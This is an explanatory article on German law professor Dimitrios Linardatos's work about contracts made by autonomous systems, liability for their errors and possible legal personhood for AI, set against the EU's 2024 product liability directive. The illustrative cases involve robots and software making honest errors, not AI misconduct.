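# Dimitrios Linardatos on attribution, liability and legal personality for autonomous AI systems

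## Who Linardatos is and the problem he addresses

Dimitrios Linardatos is a professor of private law at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. Private law governs dealings among people and firms, above all contracts and compensation for harm. His main work on artificial intelligence is a 652-page book from 2021 about machines and programs that act without a human deciding each step. It covers who is bound by a contract that such a system makes, who pays when the system injures someone, and whether the law should make some of these systems legal persons, as it did with companies long ago.

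Linardatos came to the subject from banking law. According to his *Kurz-Vita* (short CV) from the Universität des Saarlandes, he was born in Greece in 1984, studied in Marburg and took his doctorate in Munich in 2013 with a thesis on liability in cashless payments. From 2014 to 2016 he practised in Düsseldorf at Hengeler Mueller, a large German commercial law firm. He then moved to the University of Mannheim to write his habilitation, the second major thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, and completed it in April 2021. He next held an acting professorship for banking and financial market law in Liechtenstein. Since April 2023 he has held the Saarbrücken chair for civil law, law of digitalisation and business law. In December 2025 he lectured under that title in Salzburg on product liability for data services (Linardatos (2025), in *Digitale Dienste analog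 gedacht?*).

Much of the work listed in Linardatos's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), his 112-entry list of publications, still concerns banks, payments and crypto-assets. His work on AI begins with a short article, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung* (2019) ("Artificial intelligence and responsibility"), and includes a handbook on automated financial advice, a small book on dilemmas in autonomous road traffic and, from 2022, several pieces on the EU's AI Act. According to Linardatos's *Vorträge* (2025), a list of his selected talks, he spoke repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 on how high-risk AI systems obtain certification. His newest book is a student casebook, Linardatos, Roth-Isigkeit and Rückert's *Recht der Digitalisierung* (2025).

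### The book of 2021

Linardatos's *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* ("Autonomous and interconnected actants in civil law", 2021) begins with a fable from a 1908 legal journal. Five philosophers wake from a hundred years' sleep, see an electric tram and wonder what moves it. They assume wagons need horses, so one imagines a fictitious horse. Another credits the horses that the tram company used to own, and a third says the company itself is a living organism that pulls the tram. A passing schoolboy tells them to stop looking for the horse and look for the force. Linardatos thinks lawyers today are similarly inclined to force an unfamiliar phenomenon into structures they already know.

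Linardatos asks whether the law can ascribe the status of an artificial legal person to a technical system. He means a person only in a functional sense, not a moral or philosophical one. The purpose of the status would be to channel responsibility and liability to one place, which he calls, in English, a "one-stop-shop approach". He does not want old definitions to settle the question, because he regards legal definitions as agreed abbreviations that are useful for sorting facts into categories but must be tested again when the facts change.

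A technical chapter on machine learning, neural networks and blockchain follows the introduction. The third chapter, about 380 pages long, covers contracts, liability for broken contracts, liability to outsiders and organisations that run on a blockchain. In each field, Linardatos examines the existing rules and other scholars' proposed solutions before considering an artificial legal person. The fourth chapter sets out the requirements for creating such a person, from registration to a liability fund, and ends with draft statutory text.

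The manuscript reflects the law as of March 2021, so Linardatos could take account of a European Parliament draft of October 2020 on civil liability for AI, but not of the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021. The book also predates the general-purpose chatbots that arrived at the end of 2022. In its year of publication, it won a prize from the Esche Schümann Commichau foundation, which also supported the printing, and the research prize of the Deutsche Stiftung für Recht und Informatik, a German foundation for law and computing.

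### The German law behind the problem

German contract law starts from the declaration of intent (*Willenserklärung*), a statement meant to produce a legal effect. A contract forms when two such declarations, an offer and an acceptance, match. Lawyers distinguish a declaration's outer side, the words or gesture that the other party perceives, from its inner side, in which the person wants to act, knows that the act has legal weight and wants this particular deal. The two sides can differ. In the Trier wine auction, a textbook case that Linardatos also discusses, a visitor raises a hand to greet a friend and the auctioneer takes the gesture for a bid. German courts treat this as a valid declaration if the visitor could have realised, with due care, how others would understand it. The visitor may then rescind it, but must compensate anyone who relied on it.

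So people can already be legally bound to something they did not want, but there must still be a human being whose conduct can be assessed. *Konsens ohne Willen?* (2024), the abstract of a lecture at Heidelberg, says that traditionally, whether a contract comes about and whether it counts as fair depend in principle on the will of the parties, not on economic rationality or the common good. A purchasing program that picks a supplier and agrees a price has no will, and its owner may not know that the deal exists.

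Somebody must therefore answer for what the program declared. The law determines who through attribution (*Zurechnung*), which means treating an act or declaration as that of a particular person, who then bears its consequences. The German Civil Code (BGB) has settled rules for human helpers. A sales assistant who sells a coat concludes the contract for the shop. If a painter's apprentice carelessly ruins a customer's carpet, the painter is liable to the customer as if the painter had ruined it. The code came into force in 1900, and its drafters had people in mind on both sides of these rules. A large part of what Linardatos tries to settle is whether the rules also fit a machine helper.

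Liability rules determine who pays for harm. People are usually liable only if they were at fault, meaning that they acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is a failure to take the care the situation required. The victim must usually prove fault. Where the two sides have no contract, the basic rule of German tort law also protects only certain interests, such as life, health and property, and generally does not cover purely financial loss.

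Strict liability, by contrast, does not require fault. The keeper of a car must compensate people injured by its operation even if nobody drove badly, because the law allows the keeper to run a dangerous thing only on that condition. German statutes impose strict liability for particular dangers, including cars, railways and nuclear plants, but no statute imposes it for autonomous systems in general. Manufacturers are also liable under a separate regime, which requires a defect in the product but not fault.

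Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold rights and duties. Linardatos calls this usual definition somewhat tautological, though he works with it. Every human being has legal capacity from birth, and a limited company acquires it on registration. Dogs and computer programs have none, so a program cannot own money, owe a debt or be a defendant. The nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only the individual human being has legal capacity by nature, but he accepted that the state could confer it on associations. Linardatos concludes that a legal order centred on human beings has never had to reserve legal capacity for them. He also agrees with scholars who think the law ascribes legal capacity in every case, even to humans. This makes it conceivable for a machine to be a legal person but gives no reason to make it one, and Linardatos spends most of the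 book looking for such reasons.

### Actants, automation and autonomy

Linardatos uses "actant" (*Aktant*) as an umbrella term for robots, software agents, bots and multi-agent systems, in which several programs work together. The word comes from the study of narrative, and the sociologist Bruno Latour popularized it as a term for anything, human or not, that affects what happens. The term avoids prejudging the matter, since "person" implies rights and duties and "tool" implies that somebody else is always acting. Unlike a company, an actant does not come into being when people with legal capacity decide to join together.

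Only some actants raise new legal questions. An automated system follows steps that somebody set in advance, as when a vending machine releases a bottle after the right coins are inserted. An autonomous system makes its own decision within a task, often by a rule it has formed from data, and nobody has specifically determined the result. There are many degrees between the two. Linardatos connects autonomy with technical abilities such as learning, adapting to new conditions, deciding, cooperating with other systems and looking ahead. He also treats autonomy as a legal concept distinct from the engineering one.

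Unpredictability alone is a poor test of autonomy because it has several causes. Linardatos's technical chapter covers interacting algorithms, faulty sensors, surprising results of calculation and procedures that deliberately include chance. Even a fully determined program can therefore baffle its owner. A machine capable of autonomy may also run fixed routines most of the time, so in discussing contractual liability he distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from actual autonomy at the time. He also considers the purpose of the deployment and the machine's surroundings. On this approach, the same warehouse robot could count as autonomous while it finds its way through a crowded hall and as merely automated while it lifts crates at a fixed station.

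The oldest answer to this problem is that a machine is a tool, and whatever it does is the doing of the person who uses it. This answer is simple, always yields a defendant, and stops firms from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software. Linardatos objects to it as a blanket rule. In his introduction, he asks whether every machine, however independent of human will, must count as a tool, so that a particular person is responsible for every change it makes in the world. Existing rules took shape when a human being made the final decision to act or refrain. In driving, to take his example, software may now make that decision. When a system chooses among actions nobody foresaw, its action doesn't carry out a person's intention in the way a hammer blow does. The user may still have to answer for the machine, but lawyers need a reason for holding the user to account beyond calling the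 machine a tool.

### Three risks and the responsibility gap

In the book, Linardatos sorts the difficulties into autonomy risk, composite risk and interconnection risk. He takes these terms from Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist and sociologist of law, who distinguished the three risks in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018) and proposed a limited legal status for software agents in response. Linardatos cites Teubner's work in the note to his opening question about machine personhood.

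Autonomy risk comes from a system's own decisions. Suppose a department store's cleaning robot learns over several weeks that the quickest route runs past the entrance, and it knocks down a customer there. Everyone knows which machine did it, but neither the programmer nor the store chose that route, and both may have taken every reasonable precaution.

Composite risk (*Verbundrisiko*) arises when a human and a machine act so closely together that their contributions cannot be separated. For example, a radiologist and an image-analysis system might take turns analysing a scan, each narrowing down what the other examines, and miss a tumour. The question of whether the doctor or the software made the mistake may have no answer, because they produced the reading together.

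Interconnection risk (*Vernetzungsrisiko*) arises when machines interact. For example, cars from several manufacturers might exchange data with one another and with traffic lights, adjust their speeds to each other, and end up in a pile-up even though every vehicle worked as designed. Even a rule that makes the operator of the machine that caused the harm strictly liable is hard to apply here, because no single machine can be identified as the cause. Linardatos sees a related problem when customers buy hardware from one firm and software from another.

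The distinction affects the remedy. If the machine is known and only human fault is missing, the law can attribute the machine's conduct to its user or make the user strictly liable. Neither step helps much when contributions merge or causes can't be traced through a network. In his discussion of contracts, Linardatos therefore looks for possible uses of an artificial person where composite and interconnection risks are strong. Teubner later developed the scheme with the private-law scholar Anna Beckers. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, they assign a separate liability regime to each type: "actants", "hybrids" of people and AI, and "swarms" of connected systems. Their "actant" is narrower than Linardatos's, since it covers only the autonomous software agent.

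All three risks can lead to what these authors call a responsibility gap (*Verantwortungslücke*), in which a system causes harm but nobody is liable under existing law because everyone involved acted carefully. Linardatos analysed the gap by field of law in his Salzburg lecture. Contractual claims fail where the victim has no contract with the manufacturer, the data provider or the user, which is common in long supply chains. Tort law requires fault, and responsibility is spread so thinly among the participants that attribution can fail. On his reading, the EU product liability rules of 1985, which a 2024 directive replaces, left out software and data services. They also applied to a product as it was when it left the factory, which is a poor fit for a system that keeps learning.

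An uncompensated loss is not in itself a defect in the law, because private law starts from the principle that people bear their own accidental losses. Linardatos discusses this principle under its Latin name, *casum sentit dominus*. If lightning strikes a barn, the owner has no one to sue, and no lawyer calls that a gap. Calling the robot case a gap implies that it differs from lightning because someone put the system into service, profits from it and could have used it less, or not at all. That claim needs an argument for each kind of liability. Even scholars who accept it disagree about the solution. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, replied to Teubner that partial legal capacity for software agents is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he identified. Linardatos concedes that courts and practitioners seem to be managing with the traditional concepts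 of attribution for now, but he doubts that those concepts will be enough as people and autonomous systems act together more often.

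## Contracts made and performed by autonomous systems

Suppose a hospital lets a purchasing system buy its supplies, and the system orders 40,000 pairs of surgical gloves from a wholesaler at a price no employee has seen. Under most German theories the order binds the hospital, but for different reasons. The reason matters when, for example, the hospital wants to escape a bad deal or the system exceeds its budget. There is a separate dispute about what happens when the contract is valid but a machine performs it badly. Linardatos resolves both problems by treating the machine, for legal purposes, roughly like a human helper.

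### Whose declaration is it?

On the simplest account, a contract binds whoever set the machine going. The machine is a "reservoir" of declarations that its owner filled in advance. This fits a vending machine, whose owner chose the goods and the prices. But nobody at the hospital formed any intention about these gloves, and Müller (2023), in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr*, concludes that a "general will" to stand by whatever the system produces does not satisfy existing doctrine. The account is also too broad, since the programmer and the operator of the trading platform helped to set the machine going. Linardatos considers it unbalanced, as he does the idea that whoever profits from a machine should be responsible for it.

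He puts three other accounts in the same category. Some writers would pretend that the user made the declaration. Others compare the machine to a Roman slave, who had no legal capacity but could do business for the owner. A third group treats the machine as a messenger. Forster and Rieder (2021) object in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that a messenger delivers somebody else's finished declaration, whereas here the machine produces the declaration.

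A closer comparison is the signed blank form. Someone signs an order form, leaves the quantity open and lets an assistant fill it in, and the completed form counts as the signatory's declaration. Switching on the purchasing system would then correspond to signing, and each order to a completed form. German courts hold signatories to such forms even if the assistant disobeyed instructions, and do not let them rescind. Müller finds this reasonable for a single sheet of paper, because handing over a signed blank is itself a warning. A firm that switches on software gets no such warning about each of the many declarations that may follow, and it cannot recover its loss from the software as it could from a disobedient assistant. Linardatos also criticises the comparison, because a clerk who writes a quantity into a nearly finished form decides far less than a trading system that picks the securities,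 the exchange and the moment.

The strongest competing account is the "objectivised" declaration. Its supporters drop the requirement of an actual will and consider only whether a reasonable recipient would take the conduct for a declaration. The rule in the Trier wine auction case rests on similar grounds, but it covers people who make a mistake, and it lets them rescind. Müller objects that a firm using a purchasing system has made no mistake, since it wants the orders to take effect. If the firm could also rescind, it would keep the profitable contracts and drop the others, paying only for the losses the other side suffered by relying on them.

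Linardatos partly agrees with the objective view, because digital commerce runs on standard signs that everyone can read and people therefore depend less on the intentions of particular individuals. According to Müller, he objects that an objective test can attribute a message to its sender but does not settle when and how the recipient has understood it, which is a difficulty when the recipient is also a machine.

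### Risk, with agency as the model

Linardatos himself bases attribution on risk. On his account, a person's will is one of several reasons to treat a declaration as theirs. Others are people's responsibility for their own affairs, the other party's reliance and the general protection of commerce. In the glove case, the hospital chose to use the system and set its parameters, and it can find out more easily than the wholesaler how the system behaves. If every order counts as the hospital's, the hospital also has a reason to set sensible limits and check them.

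The German scholar Wiebe had already built a theory of the "electronic declaration" on similar foundations, relying mainly on the user's control over the technology. According to Müller, Wiebe relied on economic and organisational arguments instead of control where nobody can foresee what the system will do. Linardatos develops the economic arguments in detail, so his theory depends less on control than Wiebe's.

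Müller still has two objections. Applying a liability concept such as "spheres of risk" to something the user does on purpose seems contradictory to him. He also fears that contract law will no longer rest on the will of the parties if an exception for mishaps becomes the rule for most online trade. The first objection is weak, because attribution by risk does not presuppose that anyone was careless. The second is more serious. Linardatos can reply that the hospital wanted to trade through the system, but that doesn't show it wanted to buy these particular gloves.

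Linardatos uses risk to explain why the hospital must honour the order, and draws the details from the law of agency in §§ 164 ff. BGB. When an agent makes a declaration in a principal's name and within the authority the principal has given, the contract binds the principal directly. He uses these rules as a model (*Leitbild*) and prefers them to the objectivised declaration because they cover both sender and recipient, identify the party who is bound and are easier to apply consistently.

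Under § 166 BGB, what an agent knows generally counts as known to the principal. Hacker notes in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* that this is the only provision in the code that expressly attributes knowledge. A buyer who knows of a defect when concluding the contract normally loses the right to complain about it. Suppose the wholesaler's data sheet revealed that the gloves tear easily, and the system processed it before ordering. If the system is treated like an agent, the hospital counts as having known of the defect. But a neural network may hold such information only implicitly, in a form no employee can read. Strict attribution would then treat the hospital worse than if it had employed a human buyer, so Müller would limit attribution to what the user could find out with reasonable effort. Linardatos also considers implicit knowledge and testing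 systems by comparing their inputs and outputs.

Under section 166, when an agent negotiates a contract, the agent's mistakes also matter, rather than the principal's. Müller infers that a user should not be able to rescind merely because the system's deal differs from what the user had in mind. This would stop the hospital from keeping only the good contracts.

### Can a machine be like an agent?

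An agent, unlike a messenger, makes a declaration of its own. Critics object that a machine cannot do this because it lacks the mental element of a declaration. Linardatos works with a "functional" will to act. An agent's will serves to fix the content of the deal, and the purchasing system does the same when it picks the supplier, quantity and price. Since agency is only his model, a machine also need not meet every condition that the drafters wrote for people. But if a functional substitute for will is enough for the machine's declaration, it might also be enough for the user's own declaration, and agency would be superfluous. Linardatos then has to rely on the practical advantages of the agency rules, above all their treatment of knowledge and of the recipient.

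A related objection to treating software as an agent is based on § 165 BGB, which allows people with limited capacity to contract, such as sixteen-year-olds, to act as agents. Small children may not, and a machine seems even less qualified. But the rule allows minors to act as agents because the contract binds only the principal, so the minor needs no protection from it. Software needs that protection even less. This does not show that software is competent to negotiate, but the other party loses little if the user bears the risk of incompetence.

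The objection based on § 179 BGB is that a machine has no assets. Under that section, if an agent exceeds its authority and the principal refuses to approve the deal, the other party can generally claim performance or damages from the agent personally. Forster and Rieder therefore see a gap in liability when the agent is a machine. Linardatos examines why unauthorised agents are liable at all and what follows for machines, and he keeps his agency solution. He has some support in § 179 itself, which exempts minors who acted without their parents' consent and so shows that its drafters accepted that some unauthorised agents would pay nothing.

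Attribution by risk should also make the gap rare. If the system orders 400,000 pairs of gloves instead of 40,000, the error comes from a risk that the hospital introduced, and the wholesaler can hold the hospital to the order unless the mistake was obvious. This departs from ordinary agency law, under which an unauthorised agent normally does not bind the principal. The hardest cases therefore depend mainly on the risk principle, and the agency model contributes little.

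Kleiner (2021), in *Die elektronische Person*, argues that existing law cannot fully capture the declarations of autonomous systems and proposes a new legal person to make them. Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, complain that legal writers sometimes overestimate the technology. Linardatos takes a middle position. He would adapt the existing rules for most contracts and considers an artificial person only for special situations.

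### The passenger called "not yet known"

A 2012 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, shows why the recipient's side is difficult. A customer booking two seats on an airline's website typed "noch unbekannt" (not yet known) as the second passenger's name, although the site said names could not be changed later. The software confirmed the booking and the airline collected the fare. The court held that there was no contract for the second passenger. It considered how a human recipient could reasonably have understood the entry, rather than how the software would process it.

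Linardatos discusses a flight-booking case in explaining how agency law identifies the party who is bound. Müller reports that some scholars cite the ruling in support of attribution by outward appearance, because the court attached no importance to what happened inside the technology. The ruling only partly fits the agency model. If the booking software were fully the airline's agent, the way it processed the passenger's entry would count, and software that accepts any string of letters as a name would have accepted this one. The court instead considered how a human would have understood the entry. Attribution and interpretation are therefore separate questions, because the confirmation came from the airline but its meaning depended on how people could understand the exchange. That standard is less useful when two programs trade in a format that no human reads.

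Mistakes may cause more trouble in practice than attribution. In Gebauer and Huber's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna observes that few contract cases have reached the courts anywhere, and that the refrigerator that orders too much champagne still exists only in textbooks. One case that did reach the courts is *Quoine v B2C2* from Singapore. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to 13 trades at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. The majority of the judges rejected the common-law defence of unilateral mistake because the losing traders had traded in the mistaken expectation of a market price, but had not been mistaken about the terms. The programs involved followed fixed rules, so they were not autonomous.

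Wendehorst similarly finds that, although a US model law of 1999 settles attribution in principle, none of the legal systems she compares deals convincingly with defects in the formation of automated contracts. She would look first at the framework and platform agreements that usually govern such trading, because they regularly contain at least implied rules on attribution. Linardatos's theory therefore applies to fewer cases in practice, since a hospital and a wholesaler that trade through a platform, for example, will often have agreed in advance to whom automated orders are attributed.

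### Who answers for bad performance?

Hacker imagines a cleaning firm that sends a robot to a customer's flat, where a table has a base that looks like a tree trunk. The robot's neural network misidentifies the base as a real tree standing farther away, so the robot bumps into the table and a vase worth €500 breaks. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error.

If a human cleaner had carelessly broken the vase, the firm would be liable under § 278 BGB, which treats the fault of people a party uses to perform a contract as the party's own. The firm could not defend itself by showing that it chose and supervised the cleaner well, as it could in tort under § 831 BGB, which is one reason customers prefer to sue in contract. But § 278 refers to persons and to fault, and a robot is not a person and cannot be careless. If courts apply the rule literally, customers lose its protection when a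 firm replaces a cleaner with a robot. They can then sue only for the firm's own fault, and a firm that tested and maintained its robot properly will win.

Linardatos therefore wants courts to apply § 278 by analogy to "helper machines" (*Gehilfenmaschinen*). He prefers this to alternatives in the literature, such as relying on the firm's own fault alone or creating a new strict liability in contract. He argues, in part, that equal treatment requires a firm that benefits from dividing up its work to bear the same risks whether it delegates to people or to machines.

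The other part is the "responsibility triangle" (*Verantwortungsdreieck*), which Linardatos uses to show how assigning risks to the principal, here the cleaning firm, limits the manufacturer's liability. Its corners appear to be the manufacturer, the principal and the customer. The manufacturer knows the product, but the firm has what he calls deployment knowledge (*Einsatzwissen*), such as where the robot works and how often. If the firm bore none of the risk, customers harmed by an unsuitable deployment would have to claim against the manufacturer or go without compensation.

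His economic argument concerns how much a firm uses its machines. Suppose each robot visit saves the firm €10 compared with a human cleaner but causes an average of €12 in damage despite every reasonable precaution. If the firm is liable only for fault, it will send robots everywhere, because it has been careful and its customers therefore bear the €12. If it must pay for the damage regardless of fault, it will use robots only where the saving is larger than the harm.

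A human cleaner would add a fourth party, from whom the firm might recover some of its payment. Linardatos considers whether this difference undermines the analogy, but he gives the right of recovery only minor weight. He also does not think § 278 requires a helper who responds to incentives as people do. Developers can steer a learning system by other means, such as the reward functions he discusses, which are numerical scores that guide its training.

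### Risk in place of fault

The remaining problem is the wording of § 278, which attributes a helper's fault. Hacker separates this problem from the question of whether machines are comparable to human helpers, and criticises earlier writers for mixing the two. He distinguishes full, medium and weak autonomy when examining which machines the analogy can cover. On fault, he considers a guarantee liability and functional equivalents of fault, including a standard modelled on human conduct and one specific to AI. The choice between these standards could decide the vase case, because a careful human would have seen the table, but other cleaning robots might have made the same error.

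Linardatos also ties his analogy to autonomy, but he considers a functional equivalent of fault unsuitable. In his view, risk and fault are equally good grounds for attribution under § 278, so risk can replace the fault that a machine lacks. This argument has some force because § 278 already requires no fault from the principal. For example, a painter must pay for a carpet his apprentice ruins, even if he chose the apprentice with great care.

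Requiring fault on the helper's part does, however, limit liability. If an apprentice faints without warning and drops a paint pot, nobody is at fault and the painter need not pay under § 278. Without such a limit, the cleaning firm could end up guaranteeing that its robot never causes harm. Linardatos takes the standard from the contract, measuring the machine's behaviour against the duties that the particular obligation creates. This limits liability but still brings him close to the strict contractual liability that he declines to create. Wendehorst's comparison lends his approach some support. According to Gebauer and Huber's summary, she thinks legal systems that attribute by objective spheres of risk have an advantage when autonomous agents perform contracts.

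Linardatos also distinguishes machines that perform a contract from those that are only part of a production process. A robot that assembles a sofa in a highly automated factory is not, for that reason alone, helping the furniture shop perform its contract with a customer.

### An unsuitable portfolio

Linardatos uses automated investment advice, or robo-advice, as one example of how the contract sets the standard. He published a talk on it in 2017, and his chapter in his 2020 handbook covers how such services are classified and their duties of conduct. The duties depend on the classification. A service that recommends investments and leaves the decision to the customer gives investment advice, while one that trades at its own discretion manages a portfolio. German securities law requires both to establish the customer's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance for loss, and to recommend or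 buy only what is suitable. A platform that only passes on orders has lighter duties.

Suppose a customer aged 62 tells an automated adviser that she has €100,000 and needs it in three years to pay off a mortgage. The system has learned from earlier customers that people with her income tolerate losses. It overgeneralises from this and recommends putting 90 per cent into shares. She follows the advice, and shares fall by 30 per cent, leaving her with €73,000. With a suitable portfolio, say 20 per cent in shares and the rest in deposits, she would have had €94,000, ignoring interest. The firm shows that it tested and monitored the system with proper care.

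If only the firm's own fault counts, she probably recovers nothing. Tort law is unlikely to help either, because her loss is purely financial. If § 278 applies by analogy, the court compares the recommendation with what the contract required. The firm owed her advice that suited her aims, and the machine's advice did not, so the firm owes her the difference of €21,000, provided she would have accepted the suitable portfolio. She does not have to find out why the system went wrong. The firm can try to recover the money from its software supplier in a separate dispute.

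The result depends on the system being autonomous when it made the recommendation. Many such services could work from a questionnaire and a fixed table that assigns each score to a portfolio. If the table assigns a cautious customer a portfolio of shares, the analogy is unnecessary, because the firm itself adopted a bad rule and a court can examine whether it was negligent to do so. The analogy helps only the firm's customers. If the woman's brother sees the recommendation on her screen and invests his own savings the same way, he cannot rely on § 278 because he has no contract with the firm.

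## Liability to people outside any contract

A delivery company in Saarbrücken runs 200 small robots that carry groceries along the pavement at six kilometres an hour. It bought the vehicles and their sensors from one firm, licensed the navigation software from a second and subscribes to a map service from a third. In March 2021, a robot turns into a passage that the map shows as a service lane, although the city has made it a pedestrian area. The robot fails to brake and knocks down a crouching woman, who breaks her hip. The delivery company had serviced the robot on schedule and knew of no earlier problems.

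The woman has no contract with any of the four firms, so the analogy to § 278 BGB does not help her. In tort she must show that one of them was careless, so product liability, which requires only a defect, looks more promising. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, counts Linardatos among the scholars who stress that manufacturers can prevent harm by doing more than ordinary care requires. But he also found five gaps in manufacturer liability as it stood in 2021.

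The EU has since replaced its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853. Linardatos lists his submission to the European Commission's consultation on the reform and dates it to January 2021. The consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022, so he probably means January 2022. His book predates the directive, and the assessments below of how the directive affects each gap are not his.

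### The gaps in manufacturer liability

Suppose the software missed the woman because she was crouching, and no test known when the firm released it would have revealed this weakness. Under the 1985 rules, manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the time of sale. The errors of a learning system may only show up in use, so its maker will often have reason to raise this defence. However, German courts read it narrowly. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, the Federal Court of Justice asked whether experts could have recognised the general risk of the design, not the particular fault. By that standard, a software firm will struggle to argue that nobody knew image recognition can miss people in unusual postures. The new directive still lets a firm avoid liability for a truly undiscoverable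 defect, but it narrows the defence by extending the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance by being able to send updates. Mayrhofer had recommended a similar change.

The next gap arises because the delivery company bought the parts separately. A firm that sells a finished robot is liable for all of it, including a faulty program from a supplier. Here nobody sold a finished robot, so the woman has to find out which part failed, and there may be no clear answer. If the software was written for slightly faster brakes than the vehicle has, each part meets its own specification but the combination is dangerous. Linardatos discusses the fiction of a final manufacturer, which would give the victim one defendant, and the firms' costs of then settling their shares among themselves.

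The directive does not adopt such a fiction, but it narrows the gap in other ways. It ends the dispute over whether software is a product. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, which matters for the mismatched brakes. A company that produces something for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, and this might include the delivery company if it did more than plug the parts together. If several firms are liable, each owes the woman the full amount. But the hardware firm is liable for another firm's program only if it combined the program with its hardware or agreed to the combination, so a victim may still face three suppliers who each blame the other two.

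The faulty map raises the problem of data services, which the old rules did not cover. In June 2021, three months after Linardatos finished his manuscript, the European Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that wrong advice does not make the printed newspaper a defective product. Linardatos criticises a blanket exclusion of data services, arguing from the purpose of the product liability rules. His position is persuasive for the robot, because the map steers the machine as a wheel or a sensor does, without anyone reading it and weighing the advice.

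Under the new directive, a digital service is a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of continuous traffic data in a navigation system. If the software firm built the map feed into its program or approved it, the gap is closed, and both the software firm and the map firm can be liable. If the delivery company connected the map on its own initiative, the gap may remain open. The map firm can then argue that it only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

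Proof is difficult in all these situations. The woman must prove the defect, her injury and the connection between them, while the companies hold the robot's log files. Linardatos considers reversing the burden of proof and installing data recorders. Even complete logs would not settle what counts as a defect. Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, explains in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* that comparing software with a human driver is misleading, because software avoids many accidents that people cause and causes some that people would avoid. If courts compare programs with each other instead, only the best one on the market passes, and the makers of all the others must pay for every accident.

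The directive leaves that choice of standard to the courts but makes evidence easier to obtain. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect is likely. A robot that drives into a motionless person has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so this gap is much narrower. The presumptions are less useful for deciding which of three separately sold products malfunctioned.

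Finally, suppose the software firm had heard six months earlier about a similar accident in another city. German tort law obliges manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but they are liable only for negligence, and a warning may be enough. In 2008, the Federal Court of Justice held that the maker of dangerous nursing beds did not have to pay for retrofitting them. Linardatos therefore sees the lack of a strict duty to monitor and retrofit as a gap. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls its software is liable without fault if a missing safety update makes the product unsafe. This nearly closes the gap for software. But the directive does not itself create a duty to supply updates, and it does little about a brake that turns out after sale to be too weak and needs replacing.

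Control can also pass to the user. In 2024, Linardatos published an article on how responsibility for high-risk AI shifts along the value chain. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's safety duties. Under the directive's parallel liability rule, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The delivery company could fall under this rule if it retrained the navigation software on its own street footage. Mayrhofer criticised the 2022 draft of the rule, arguing that a company that retrains a system with the developer's permission would probably escape liability, and that victims can hardly know whether the developer gave permission.

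### The law in December 2026

EU directives take effect between private parties only through national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote on the government's bill for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. It passed the bill that week, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new Product Liability Act applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers.

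The new rules cover only products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after that date. The old law still applies to pavement robots already in use, so the gaps Linardatos described in 2021 will matter in court for years.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, covering fault-based claims, including those against users. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation but, as Mayrhofer explains, it did not introduce strict liability. Five years after the transposition deadline, the Commission would have reviewed whether some operators of AI systems should be strictly liable. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, which also ended the planned review. The EU has therefore not addressed the user's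 side of the problem for which Linardatos proposes a new rule.

### Strict liability for the user

Even perfect product liability law would leave some victims without compensation. A delivery robot might be as safe as anyone could reasonably expect and still hit someone once in every 100,000 trips. That person would have no claim against the manufacturers, because the robot has no defect, or against the delivery company, because it was careful.

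German scholars have tried to fill this gap by analogy, and the choice of analogy largely decides the result. If the robot is like an employee under § 831 BGB, the company avoids liability by proving that it selected and supervised the machine properly. If it is like an animal under § 833 BGB, keepers of pets are strictly liable, while keepers of working animals can avoid liability by showing that they took care. A grocery robot is more like a working animal. If the robot is like a car, the company is liable regardless of care. Linardatos criticises these approaches on methodological grounds and looks for a justification that does not depend on resemblance.

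Linardatos rejects several common arguments for holding users strictly liable. He does not think the novelty of a danger justifies it, and Mayrhofer reports that in this context he argues that incentives for further development should go primarily to the manufacturer. Novelty also wears off, and a new machine may be safer than the person it replaces. As he does for contracts, Linardatos also rejects the idea that users should pay because they benefit. The manufacturers, the map firm and the customers benefit from the delivery robot too, so benefit alone is not a reason to single out the delivery company. He also rejects the argument that users are closer to the facts and should therefore be liable when victims lack evidence. A company that runs sealed software may know no more about an error than the injured person does.

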